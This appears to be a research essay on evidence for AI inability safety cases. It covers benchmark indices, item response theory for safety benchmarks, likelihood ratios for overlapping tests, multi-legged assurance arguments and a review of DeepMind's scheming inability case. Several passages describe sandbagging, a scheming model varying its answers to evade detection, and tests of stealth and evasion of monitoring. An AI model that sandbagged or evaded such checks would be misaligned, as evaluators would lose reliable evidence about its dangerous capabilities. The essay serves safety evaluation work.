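For an inability argument, the worrying case is a model that is ordinary at everything except hacking. Suppose a model performs at a level of 145 on 37 benchmarks and at 165 on one hacking benchmark. Its simple average is 145.5, which implies an expected score of 29% on a hacking test with a slope of 0.2 and a difficulty of 150, but its hacking level of 165 implies 95%. The index is not exactly an average, but it can hide a specialist in the same way. Epoch AI acknowledges that highly specialised models may get low values despite being very capable in their own field.

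This is close to the real situation. Of the 38 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used, only Cybench is devoted to hacking. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the general index still draws on almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. Epoch therefore publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and had to add 34 benchmarks to build the cybersecurity index. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has a score on the cybersecurity index but not on the general one.

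A narrower index still averages over different skills. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks and concludes that Mythos Preview was a major advance in developing exploits. Most of those benchmarks measure exploit development. An attack on a company network also takes other skills, so a low value on such an index would leave much of the claim about M untested.

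### Safety benchmarks need more than one scale

In the largest application of item response theory to AI safety, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 192 language models to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions. Safety benchmarks measure how a model behaves, for example whether it refuses harmful requests, and not what it can do. A high score means that the model behaved as the benchmark's designers wanted, and doesn't show that it lacks any capability.

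They estimated each model's position on each benchmark separately, then used factor analysis on the 134 models with complete data. One factor explained only 47% of the variation between models. Two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The statistical criteria disagreed about whether to keep two or three, and the researchers treat only the existence of at least two as a robust finding. The three-factor version grouped the benchmarks as follows:

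| Factor | Benchmarks | What earns a high score | Who or what does the scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB | Refusing harmful requests | A language model |
| Refusal strictness, reversed | OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | A language model |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Answering truthfully | A text-similarity program |
| Truthfulness | Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | A trained classifier |
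| Contextual harm | AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | A search for set phrases |
| Contextual harm | Health-ORSC | Responding safely to health requests | A search for set phrases |

One reason for caution about the three factors is that the grouping could reflect scoring methods as well as types of behaviour, and we can't separate the two with these eight benchmarks. As the last column shows, the benchmarks in the first group are the only ones judged by a language model, and the two in the third group are the only ones scored by searching for set phrases. It is also odd that Do-Not-Answer, a test of refusal, is grouped with truthfulness. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that their names for the factors are summaries and not necessarily validated constructs.

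The evidence for redundant and opposed benchmarks is stronger. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated 0.89, so running both adds little. Both correlated negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, between −0.67 and −0.77, because a model that refuses more often tends to refuse harmless requests too. If an evaluator averages the three scores, the signals partly cancel, and the mean correlation between the benchmarks is about −0.18. If the evaluator reverses OR-Bench-Hard first, the mean correlation is 0.78 and the average score becomes a coherent measure of how readily a model refuses. But it no longer measures safety, because a model could raise it by refusing everything.

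### Shorter tests

Once researchers know which questions are informative, they can drop most of the others. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a fixed 25-question test for each of three factors and tried the tests on models not used to choose the questions. For refusal strictness, the short test's ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.94 with the full benchmarks' ranking, compared with 0.90 for 25 random questions. The improvement over random questions was larger for truthfulness, from 0.67 to 0.83, but very small for contextual harm, from 0.87 to 0.89.

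In an adaptive test, the computer chooses each question based on the model's earlier answers. About ten questions chosen this way, 1% to 3% of the full benchmark, gave score estimates on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than ten random questions. With 50 questions, however, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

A developer could use a short test to recheck a model after every update, when running thousands of questions each time would be expensive. But a short test can only reproduce the full benchmark's result, so if the full benchmark is a poor guide to behaviour in deployment, the short one will be too. The short test's questions may also stop being informative for new models.

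### Detecting models that change their behaviour

Item response theory can also flag suspicious patterns of answers. To test this, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Depending on the run, the instruction applied to every question, only to the type of harm on which the model was weakest, or only when a certain phrase appeared. The researchers call this sandbagging, but it made the models look safer, whereas sandbagging on a capability benchmark would make them look weaker.

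Their first method looked for answers that were improbable given the model's estimated position, such as failing easy questions while passing hard ones. They set it to raise a false alarm for 10% of ordinary models. It caught 28 of 31 runs in which the model was cautious about only one type of harm, and 29 of 30 with the trigger phrase. But it caught only 11 of the 31 runs in which the model was cautious throughout, because a consistently cautious model looks like a different, stricter one.

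The second method compared a model's position on a 40-question test with its earlier position, and caught 84% of the consistently cautious runs. Together, the two methods caught between 94% and 97% of each kind of run. A third method compared individual answers with the model's earlier ones to detect whether an online service had switched models. It correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models.

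These methods would help M's developer less than the detection rates suggest. If M underperformed equally on every hacking exercise, its answers could look like those of a weaker model. The best defence against that in the study was a comparison with past results, but a new model may have no trusted past results. The researchers tested only models that followed an instruction in the prompt, not models trained to evade detection, and they warn that a scheming model could vary its answers more cleverly.

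### Different signals inside one benchmark

Even a single benchmark may need more than one scale. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) analysed 100 models' results on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Its method allows each question to depend on several abilities and uses no information about what each benchmark is meant to measure. It found two main dimensions, which Ai2 interprets as safety and general reasoning.

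Most benchmarks matched their labels, but some mixed questions that measure different things. HarmBench's ordinary questions, such as requests for a phishing email, were closely related to the safety dimension, but its copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics, were much less so. Of WildJailbreak's 2,250 questions, 250 are harmless requests that test for excessive refusal, and these depended more on general reasoning. A developer that quoted only a benchmark's overall score would combine two results that may need different explanations.

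BenchMIRT also supports two findings from the correlation studies. BBQ, the test of social bias, correlated 0.85 with general reasoning and barely with safety. WMDP, the test of dangerous knowledge, was again scored so that knowing less counts as better, and it correlated −0.89 with general reasoning. BenchMIRT used individual questions and a different set of models, so the earlier results are less likely to be peculiar to one method.

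BenchMIRT's question-level estimates correctly predicted 79% of the time whether a model would succeed on a question that Ai2 had withheld. Assuming that a model does about equally well on every question in a benchmark was right 70% of the time. But the ordinary average was slightly better for ranking models on withheld questions. All the models dated from March 2025 or earlier, and a different collection of benchmarks might have produced different dimensions. Ai2 also warns that someone could use its estimates to remove the most revealing safety questions, leaving an easier test that an unsafe model could pass.

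### Does capability have a unit?

Some critics deny that a common scale measures amounts of capability. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that this would require an interval scale, on which one more unit always means the same improvement, as one more degree Celsius always means the same increase in temperature. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is not 50% better at maths than someone who gets 4. Applying an S-curve to the scores does not solve this, because the statistical model's assumptions then determine the spacing of the scale. The same progress looks linear on Epoch's index and exponential on METR's time horizon, and we can't tell from the data which is right.

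Epoch AI says its scale is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things we care about need not be linear in those units. A robustness check by Ho and colleagues gives Lewis some support. They replaced the S-curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the scores just as well. The two curves imply different spacing between models near the top or bottom of a benchmark, so the fact that either one fits well is no evidence that its units are equal.

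How much this matters depends on the claim in the safety case. M's developer can predict a score on a new exercise set without assuming equal units, because any curve that fits the data well in that range will give a similar prediction. A claim that M is "ten points below the danger level, or about a year of progress" relies much more on that assumption. Lewis's objection is a reason for a developer to state any margin for future improvement, such as the one-year margin in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, as expected performance on particular tasks rather than as a distance on an index.

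A related objection is that researchers create benchmarks in response to what current models can and can't do, so the index and the time horizon could share a distortion. The faster progress that both show from 2024 might partly reflect how people choose tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* raises the more specific concern that the acceleration may be smaller for tasks whose results are hard to check, since developers can more easily train models on tasks with clear right answers.

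Epoch also acknowledges that developers may report only their best results, which it tries to offset by running its own evaluations and using independent leaderboards. Developers may also train for particular benchmarks, and Epoch sees some evidence that this is more common among models with public weights. Ho and colleagues looked for signs of such training by comparing estimated capability on benchmarks that leading companies advertise and on those they don't. It was 0.12 units higher on the advertised ones, about a fifth of the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, but random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences as large.

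A model's index value can also change without any new test of that model, because Epoch recalculates the whole scale when it adds data. If M's developer set its capability threshold at 150, other models' results could move M across it. The developer would have to fix the version of the index and the list of benchmarks before testing M.

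## How much evidence do overlapping results add up to?

M's developer needs a measure of evidence to work out how far M's overlapping scores fall short of five separate pieces of evidence. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

M's question sets are nearly saturated, so suppose the developer replaces its five tests with harder ones, each with a pass mark, and M fails all five. The claim is that M cannot attack a company network unaided. Assume an incapable model always fails these tests, while a capable one fails each with probability 0.2, perhaps because it makes an unlucky choice early. A single failure is then 1/0.2 = 5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

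The ratio tells the developer how far to change its mind:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

Someone who began by thinking M equally likely to be capable or incapable, which is odds of 1 to 1, should move to 5 to 1 after one failure. That is an 83% probability that M is incapable. If the five results are independent, their ratios multiply:

$$5 \times 5 \times 5 \times 5 \times 5 = 3{,}125$$

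The odds are now 3,125 to 1, and the probability that M is capable has fallen to about 0.03%.

Independence here means only that, once we know whether M is capable, learning that it failed one test does not change the probability that it fails another. Two hacking tests can be independent in this sense and still agree closely across many models, because good hackers pass both and bad ones fail both. They are not independent if something other than hacking ability makes a model fail both.

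The total also depends heavily on the 0.2 failure rate for capable models. If they failed half the time, five independent failures would give a ratio of only 32. The developer has to measure this rate by running the tests on models it already knows to be capable, because it can't be estimated from M's scores.

### A shared cause limits the evidence

Now add a 5% chance that the developer's elicitation is too weak for this kind of work, so that even a capable model would fail every test. A capable model can then fail all $n$ tests in two ways. Either the elicitation is too weak, or it is adequate and the model happens to fail each test separately:

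$$P(n \text{ failures} \mid \text{capable}) = 0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.2^n$$

The second term shrinks quickly as the developer adds tests, but the first stays at 0.05. An incapable model still fails with certainty, so the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by this sum and cannot exceed 1/0.05 = 20.

| Tests failed | Ratio if the results are independent | Ratio with a 5% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4.2 |
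| 2 | 25 | 11.4 |
| 3 | 125 | 17.4 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 19.9 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | just under 20 |

If the developer starts from even odds, the probability that M is capable after five failures is now 4.8%, about 150 times the earlier figure. If M is capable, the probability that weak elicitation explains the five failures is over 99%. The developer would therefore learn almost nothing from a sixth test with the same elicitation.

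The developer would do better to reduce the 5% chance of weak elicitation. At 1%, two failed tests would give a ratio of 20.2, more than any number of tests could give at 5%. It would also help to stop the tests from sharing the fault. If each test had an independent 5% chance of weak elicitation, each would be as likely to mislead the developer as it is now, but five failures would give a ratio of about 1,260 instead of 19.9.

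### The effective number of tests

Most benchmarks give a numerical score, and reducing that score to pass or fail discards information. Using the scores, a simple formula gives the number of independent tests that would provide as much evidence as a given set of overlapping ones.

Suppose the developer averages $n$ scores. Each contains an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors in any two scores have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the average is

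$$\frac{1}{n^2}\left[n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(n-1)\rho\right]$$

The first term in the brackets on the left comes from the scores' own errors, and the second from the $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs of different scores. With $k$ independent tests, the variance would be $\sigma^2/k$. Setting the two equal and solving for $k$ gives the effective number of tests:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

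As $n$ grows, this approaches $1/\rho$ and never passes it.

| Correlation between errors | Five tests are worth | Twenty tests are worth | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |

The formula assumes that errors are normally distributed and behave the same way for capable and incapable models, that every pair of tests has the same correlation, and that all tests are equally precise and equally good at separating the two kinds of model. Under these assumptions, the expected log likelihood ratio from $n$ tests is $n_{\text{eff}}$ times that from one test, so the formula measures evidence as well as the precision of an average.

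The $\rho$ in the formula should be the correlation that would remain among models with the same hacking ability, not the correlation across a leaderboard. Zhu's benchmarks had an average leaderboard correlation of 0.79, which would imply that no number of them could be worth more than 1.3 tests. But much of that correlation exists because some models really are better than others, which is what tests are meant to detect. The correct $\rho$ is hard to estimate because nobody knows the models' true abilities, and controlling for general capability gives only an approximation.

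A small correlation can also hide a serious shared fault. In the example with weak elicitation, a capable model's failures on any two tests have a correlation of only one-sixth. According to the formula, five such tests are worth three independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than six. Six independent tests, each with a ratio of 4.2, would give a combined ratio of about 5,200, but the true maximum is 20. The formula fails here because the errors are not normally distributed. The tests are independent 95% of the time and fail together the other 5%. A developer who has identified a possible common fault should include it directly in the calculation, as in the previous section, rather than rely on a correlation to capture it.

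### Arguments with several legs

Safety engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. They sometimes support one claim with two lines of argument, or legs, so that the claim can still hold if one leg has a weakness. The safety case for Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station used a two-legged argument for the software that shuts down the reactor. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, asked how much confidence a second leg adds.

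Their example is a protection system that should fail fewer than one in 1,000 times when it has to act. If it gets through 4,603 test demands without a failure, engineers can be 99% confident in this claim, assuming that the test demands are independent and resemble real ones. If the engineers are only 99% sure of that assumption, and cautiously treat the claim as false whenever the assumption is false, their doubt roughly doubles, from 1% to 2%. Running more tests can reduce the original 1% but not the 1% added by doubt about the assumption. M's developer is in the same position, where the assumption is that elicitation was adequate.

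A second leg helps to the extent that its assumptions can hold when those of the first leg fail. Let $\alpha$ be the doubt that remains when a leg's assumptions are true, and let $r$ be the probability that both legs' assumptions are false. If the engineers cautiously give two sound legs no more credit than one, their doubt is at most

$$\alpha(1-r) + r$$

Bloomfield and Littlewood set $\alpha$ at 10% and gave each leg a 10% chance of resting on a false assumption. The value of the second leg then depends entirely on how often the assumptions fail together:

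| Argument | Chance that both assumptions are false | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| One leg | Does not apply | 81% |
| Two legs that always fail together | 10% | 81% |
| Two legs with some shared doubt | 5% | 85.5% |
| Two legs that fail together as often as independent ones would | 1% | 89.1% |
| Two legs that never fail together | 0% | 90% |

The 90% limit comes from treating two sound legs cautiously. If two sound legs instead made the claim certain, the 89.1% figure would rise to 97.2%. Combining different kinds of legs can also give higher confidence. When Bloomfield and Littlewood combined the statistical leg with a mathematical proof that the software was free of faults, confidence reached 98.1%, provided the two legs' assumptions were independent.

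Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that engineers can often justify such independence. If engineers found that their test demands were unrealistic, they would have reason to suspect that they had misunderstood the system in other ways too. Bloomfield and Littlewood also cite a historical study of measurements of physical constants, such as the speed of light. For more than a century, physicists were overconfident about the accuracy of their values, even though many different people were checking the results.

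If M's developer runs another set of exercises, the results add evidence to the same leg of the argument. An analysis of M's training data might count as a second leg. If it showed that M had seen almost nothing about exploiting software, neither weak elicitation nor sandbagging could explain that finding. The analysis would have weaknesses too, since M might have worked out the techniques from general programming knowledge, but they are largely different from the weaknesses of the exercises.

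### When a further good result lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, showed that adding a second supporting argument can reduce confidence in a claim. This seems counterintuitive if we compare the second argument to a backup pump, which cannot make a cooling system less reliable if it only starts when the main pump fails.

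In one model, a claim about software rests on two lines of evidence, called legs. In the testing leg, engineers run the software many times and use a procedure called an oracle to judge whether each output is right. In the verification leg, they prove mathematically that the program meets its written specification. People who misunderstand the system may well get both the oracle and the specification wrong.

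Adding a second leg often reduces doubt, but by less than it would if the two legs were independent. Under one set of assumptions, each leg alone left a doubt of 0.12, and the two together left 0.045. Multiplying the two doubts, as if the legs were independent, would have given 0.014.

In another case, an expert begins 80% confident in the claim. A successful proof alone would raise this to 96.6%, and 10,006 tests without a failure would raise it to 99.96%. But if the expert learns of the successful proof after seeing the tests, confidence falls from 99.96% to 96.7%. This happens because the expert gave the program less than a 1% chance of passing verification against a correct specification, while the model cautiously assumes that any program passes against an incorrect one. The successful proof therefore raises the probability of an incorrect specification from 0.04% to 3.7%. The expert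 also believes that an incorrect specification usually comes with a faulty oracle, so the tests lose much of their value.

Favorable evidence can lower confidence even when an argument has only one leg. In another example, 17,921 tests without a failure lowered confidence from 99.6% to 66.8%, because such a clean record made it more likely that the oracle was missing failures. Littlewood and Wright concede that some of the numbers in their examples seem unlikely to match a real expert's beliefs, and they take no position on whether real safety cases behave this way.

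M's tests can produce the same effect with less extreme numbers. Suppose M has failed four hard tests, there is a 5% chance of a shared fault that makes any model fail everything, and the developer began with even odds that M is capable. The developer should now be 95% confident that M is incapable. It then adds an easy test, which M also fails. Without the fault, a capable model would always pass this test and an incapable one would pass 90% of the time.

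Taken alone, this failure supports the claim that M is incapable, with a likelihood ratio of 0.145/0.05 = 2.9. But it reduces the developer's confidence in that claim from 95% to 74%. A capable model could fail the easy test only because of the fault, which would also explain the four earlier failures, so those no longer count as evidence that M is incapable. The new failure also raises the probability of a fault from about 10% to 51%. The developer should check for the fault before it reports five failures out of five as strong evidence.

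### Does more varied evidence always help?

Philosophers of science have studied a more general version of this question. The variety-of-evidence thesis holds that, other things being equal, more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, found exceptions to it.

In their model, a scientist tests a hypothesis by checking its predictions with an instrument. The instrument is fully reliable with probability $r$. Otherwise it is a randomiser, which reports that a prediction has come true with probability $a$, whatever the facts. Suppose the scientist has one positive report and can get a second on the same prediction, either from the same instrument or from a new one that is equally trustworthy. If the second report is also positive, the new instrument gives more support only when

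$$(1-a)(1-r) < \tfrac{1}{2}$$

For example, let $r$ and $a$ both be 0.2. Two positive reports from one instrument then have a likelihood ratio of 7.25 in favour of the prediction, compared with 5.06 for one report from each of two instruments. A randomiser would rarely give two positive reports in a row, so the repetition is good evidence that the instrument works. One report from each of two instruments does not provide this evidence, because neither instrument repeats a result.

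Bovens and Hartmann also considered a single instrument that checks two different predictions. Let each prediction come true with probability $p$ if the hypothesis is true and with a lower probability $q$ if it is false. A second positive report then lowers confidence in the hypothesis when

$$rpq < (1-r)\,a\,(a-p-q)$$

This requires $a$ to be greater than $p+q$. The scientist must be checking for things that seldom happen even if the hypothesis is true, with an instrument that usually gives a positive report when it is broken. With $r = 0.5$, $a = 0.9$, $p = 0.4$ and $q = 0.05$, the likelihood ratio falls from 1.37 after one positive report to 1.19 after two.

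In an inability argument, the prediction is that the model will fail. If an incapable model always fails, $p$ is 1 and the condition cannot hold, because the probability $a$ can't be greater than 1. This exception therefore can't apply to M's hard tests, but it could have applied to its easy test, which an incapable model should usually have passed.

These results depend heavily on how faulty sources behave. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected to treating them as randomisers and modelled them as systematically biased, so that a faulty source keeps giving the same answer. This better describes weak elicitation or consistent sandbagging, either of which can make a model fail repeatedly. Repeated results from such a source give no reassurance that it is reliable, and the variety-of-evidence thesis holds when Claveau compares completely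 shared reliability with completely independent reliability. The thesis can still fail for intermediate degrees of independence, but in Claveau's model only if the sources are at least 82% likely to be unreliable.

In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier combined biased sources with the different predictions in Bovens and Hartmann's model. They proved that, other things being equal, two positive reports always give more support if the sources' reliability is independent than if it is shared. M's tests are a special case. With a 5% chance of weak elicitation, two failures have a ratio of 11.4 if the tests share the elicitation and 17.4 if each has its own.

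However, Claveau and Grenier found that checking one prediction twice can provide stronger evidence than checking two different predictions, even when the source is trustworthy. Suppose a source is 90% likely to be reliable and, if biased, is equally likely to lean either way. It checks predictions that come true 20% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 5% of the time if it is false. Two positive reports on one prediction have a likelihood ratio of 2.4. Two positive reports on different predictions have a ratio of only 1.6, because two unlikely results from the same source raise the suspicion that it is biased. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

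All these models assume that an unreliable source gives no information. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) criticises this assumption and proposes a different account of both reliability and unreliability. The criticism also applies to the example with M, since weak elicitation usually makes a test harder without making it impossible. If weak elicitation raised a capable model's chance of failing each test from 20% to 80%, the ratio for five failures would be about 60 instead of 19.9. The ratio would have no fixed ceiling, but each further failure would multiply it by only slightly more than 1.25.

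A developer can also check its instruments directly. Bovens and Hartmann discuss calibration, and give the example of archaeologists who test a dating technique on artefacts with dates carved into them. M's developer could run the five tests on another model that it knows can carry out network attacks. Suppose the 5% chance of a shared fault consists of a 4% chance that the agent software is broken for every model and a 1% chance that M is sandbagging. If the other model passes, the software works, and the ceiling on the likelihood ratio rises from 20 to about 100. The 1% chance of sandbagging remains, because the other model's success is no evidence that M was trying.

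### The review of DeepMind's evidence

The tests in Google DeepMind's inability case for Gemini 2.5 Pro raise these problems. DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm by scheming, and that Gemini was not capable enough in at least one of them. If lacking either ability would prevent the harm, which is a separate question, the case has two lines of argument, and either would be sufficient.

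*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026, examined the evidence for both claims. Six reviewers worked on it for about one day a week over three months, with limited contact with DeepMind. For each claim, they judged whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false, which is the comparison a likelihood ratio expresses. They gave one of five grades: strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation.

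| Ability | Claim | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth | The tasks reflect the stealth that real scheming requires | Moderate confirmation |
| Stealth | The model does worse than humans on the tasks | Moderate confirmation |
| Stealth | The model lacks the stealth of the most skilled humans | Weak confirmation |
| Situational awareness | A model that fails the tasks lacks basic situational awareness | Weak confirmation |
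| Situational awareness | The model fails the tasks | Moderate confirmation |
| Situational awareness | The model lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak confirmation |

No claim received the highest grade. The claims about Gemini's performance on the tasks received higher grades than the claims about its abilities, which are the ones the safety case needs.

The reviewers estimated that the eleven situational awareness tests amount to about three by sorting them into kinds, not by using correlations. The formula for the effective number of tests gives a similar answer under plausible assumptions. If the errors in the nine tests that involve a configuration file had a pairwise correlation of 0.8, those nine would be worth 1.2 independent tests. If the other two were independent, the total would be 3.2.

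Three may still be too high, because the eleven tests share other features. Most run the model as an agent on a Linux system, and most take place within a single session. A model with considerable situational awareness could have failed them because it used tools poorly or gave up too easily. The tests would also miss awareness that builds up over several sessions or depends on information supplied by other software.

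The five stealth tests are more varied, but Barrett and colleagues found that only two meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. These two test concealment and evasion of monitoring fairly directly. A third is a long strategic task that a model could fail because it plans badly. The reviewers counted the remaining two as weak evidence against the claim, and thought one of them measured persuasion more than stealth. Reporting that a model took five stealth tests therefore overstates the evidence about stealth.

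The two legs also share the assumption that Gemini was not sandbagging. Suppose, for illustration, that each leg had a 10% chance of being wrong. If the legs were independent, the chance that both were wrong would be 1%. But if there were a 5% chance that sandbagging had spoiled the results of both, the chance that both were wrong would be at least 5%, however many tests DeepMind added to either leg.

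Barrett and colleagues considered turning their grades into likelihood ratios but decided against it because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. They also thought the main disagreements were about whether the tests measured the right abilities and whether the results would carry over to deployment, and that more precise arithmetic would not settle either. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence said that the exercise made them examine it from different angles, but that its results were not directly useful.

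Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright argued in *Confidence* (2007) that assessing risk properly requires a number for the confidence in each claim. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby present a method for assigning probabilities to arguments built in the Assurance 2.0 framework. Robin Bloomfield also took part in the Gemini review, which used that framework.

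The reviewers were right to avoid a single figure, which would have looked far more exact than the evidence allowed, but a range would have been informative. Suppose a model with dangerous situational awareness would fail each test half the time and a model without it would always fail. If the eleven tests were independent, failing them all would give a likelihood ratio of 2,048 in favor of the model lacking dangerous situational awareness. If they amount to only three distinct tests, the ratio is 8. It falls to 5.9 with a 5% chance that sandbagging makes a model with that awareness fail every test, and to 3.3 with a 20% chance. People who disagree about sandbagging would choose different values between 3.3 and 8, but they could all reject 2,048.

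## When does failing one test rule out a more dangerous capability?

One failed test can carry more weight than a dozen others if it measures a skill that the harm cannot happen without. M's developer might argue as follows:

1. To take over a company network, M would have to move from one machine to the next.
2. M cannot move from one machine to the next.
3. Therefore, M cannot take over a company network.

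The conclusion follows from the premises, so the developer doesn't have to test the complete attack. DeepMind's case for Gemini used the same form of argument, with stealth and situational awareness as the required skills. But doubts about the two premises can add up. A developer who is 90% sure of each may be only 80% sure that both are true, because they could be false in different circumstances.

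### Is the skill necessary?

A skill is necessary only if every route to the harm needs it. Suppose M can get into a network either by finding and exploiting a software flaw or by persuading an employee to hand over a password. In both cases it then has to move between machines:

$$\text{takeover} = \big[(\text{find} \wedge \text{exploit}) \vee \text{persuade}\big] \wedge \text{move}$$

Here $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". If M could not move between machines, both routes would be blocked, whereas being unable to exploit flaws would block only the first. The developer should therefore look for a skill that all the known routes share, and then check whether an unlisted route avoids it. For example, if the stolen password opened the company's central administration system, M might control every machine from there without breaking into them one by one.

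Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, draw such dependencies as a capability graph. Each point is a capability, and arrows show which capabilities depend on or influence others. M's graph would have arrows from "find" to "exploit", and from both "exploit" and "persuade" to "move". The arrows alone don't show whether M needs both of two skills or only one, so the developer has to add that information. An arrow that means only "influences" doesn't support the argument. For example, being good at programming makes hacking easier, but a poor programmer may still be able to hack. Balesni and colleagues also require the graph to include every relevant capability, but they know of no agreed procedure for ensuring this.

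A person or a tool can also supply the missing skill. The word "unaided" in the developer's claim excludes a human partner, but it leaves open whether M may download an attack program or use another AI model. Balesni and colleagues warn that a highly autonomous system could acquire such resources without its operator intending it. Once M is on sale, an attacker who already knows how to move between machines could do that part and leave the rest to M, and the developer would need a separate argument about that risk.

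### Why one success outweighs many failures

A test result is a lower bound on ability. M solved 18 of 40 exercises, mainly attacks on websites, so its developer can no longer claim that M is unable to exploit website flaws, only that M is not good enough at exploiting them to be dangerous. One complete takeover of the simulated network would refute the claim that M cannot take over a network of that kind. M's ten failures there are consistent with that claim but don't prove it.

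Suppose each attempt by M had an independent 5% chance of success. M would have a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row, yet an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 99.4% chance of at least one success. To exclude a 1% success rate with 95% confidence, the developer would need to see 299 failures in a row.

These figures apply only to the conditions of the test, and a model that fails under one set of conditions may succeed under another. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in May 2026, gives an example. AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text that the model reads or writes) per task. Under this limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six tasks that take experts more than eight hours. Without the limit, it also succeeded on every attempt at the sixth.

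A model can also fail a test before it reaches the skill being tested. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model had failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control systems. But the model got stuck on the network's ordinary office computers, so AISI warned that the result did not necessarily show that it was weak at attacking industrial equipment. A newer version completed the simulation a month later.

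M's developer has the same problem. M never got past step 9 of 25. If the attack first requires moving to another machine at step 12, M has never attempted that skill, which the developer's argument depends on. The developer could test it by starting M at step 12 with the earlier steps already done.

Successes can also mislead, for example if the solution was in the model's training data or the scoring program was faulty. But the developer can usually check a success by reading the record of what the model did. The record of a failure may reveal a software fault, but it can't show everything the model might have done with better tools or more time.

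### The cyber inability template, applied to M

The template by Goemans and colleagues turns this kind of reasoning into a chain of claims, from the objective that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk down to test results. They set no number for "unacceptable" because they think tying test scores to a numerical limit would suggest more rigour than current methods have.

Goemans and colleagues next separate conventional attacks, which use known techniques, from novel ones. The prerequisite argument covers only conventional attacks, because a developer can't design tests for attacks that nobody has thought of. For novel attacks, they rely on monitoring after release, a commitment to revise the safety case, and an emergency procedure for taking the model offline. They note that harm could come too fast for monitoring to help, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a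 product.

The developer writes risk models that each combine an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert uses the AI model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure, such as energy or water systems. This attacker is someone like a data analyst, with up to $1,000 and several weeks, while the cybersecurity apprentice used as the threshold has one to three years of professional experience.

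Developers need to test at least the easiest risk models, on the theory that an AI model that can't help with these is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. This theory infers from failure at one task that the model can't do something more dangerous, which assumes that AI models find the same things easy as people do. In AISI's experience, they often don't. In its May report, AISI observes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly but easily completes others that people find hard.

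The developer then chooses proxy tasks for each risk model, here the separate suites for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and sets a threshold for each suite. The thresholds can be based on experts' estimates of how non-experts and apprentices would score, as well as on measurements. One defeater at this step is that skills can interact, so separate scores may not reflect what a model can do when it combines those skills.

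Next, the developer decides how to run the tests. The model can work alone, work with hints from an evaluator, or help human volunteers. Experiments with volunteers are expensive, and the volunteers may be less motivated than real attackers. Tests of the model alone are still needed even when the concern is human misuse, because a skilled attacker could build an autonomous agent that does better than the attacker would by chatting with the model. Finally, the developer reports the results, has someone independent check them, and argues that neither weak elicitation nor sandbagging explains the low scores. Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the task, can help address both problems, but it may fail if the examples demonstrate a strategy that doesn't suit the model.

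The template needs some changes for M, because it concerns models that help people, while M's developer has made a claim about M acting alone. Goemans and colleagues leave autonomous attacks to future research, but the same steps apply:

| Step | What M's developer would claim | Weakness in M's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model | The easiest serious attack is one in which M takes over an ordinary company's network | The developer has not ruled out easier routes, such as stealing a password |
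| Proxy tasks | The exercises represent finding and exploiting flaws, and the simulation represents a complete attack | Most exercises involve websites, whereas the template also covers attacks on operating systems |
| Threshold | An attacker below apprentice level could not take over the network | The developer has not measured how apprentices do on these tests |
| Results | M scores below apprentices | M's samples are small, and it may never have reached the later skills in the simulation |
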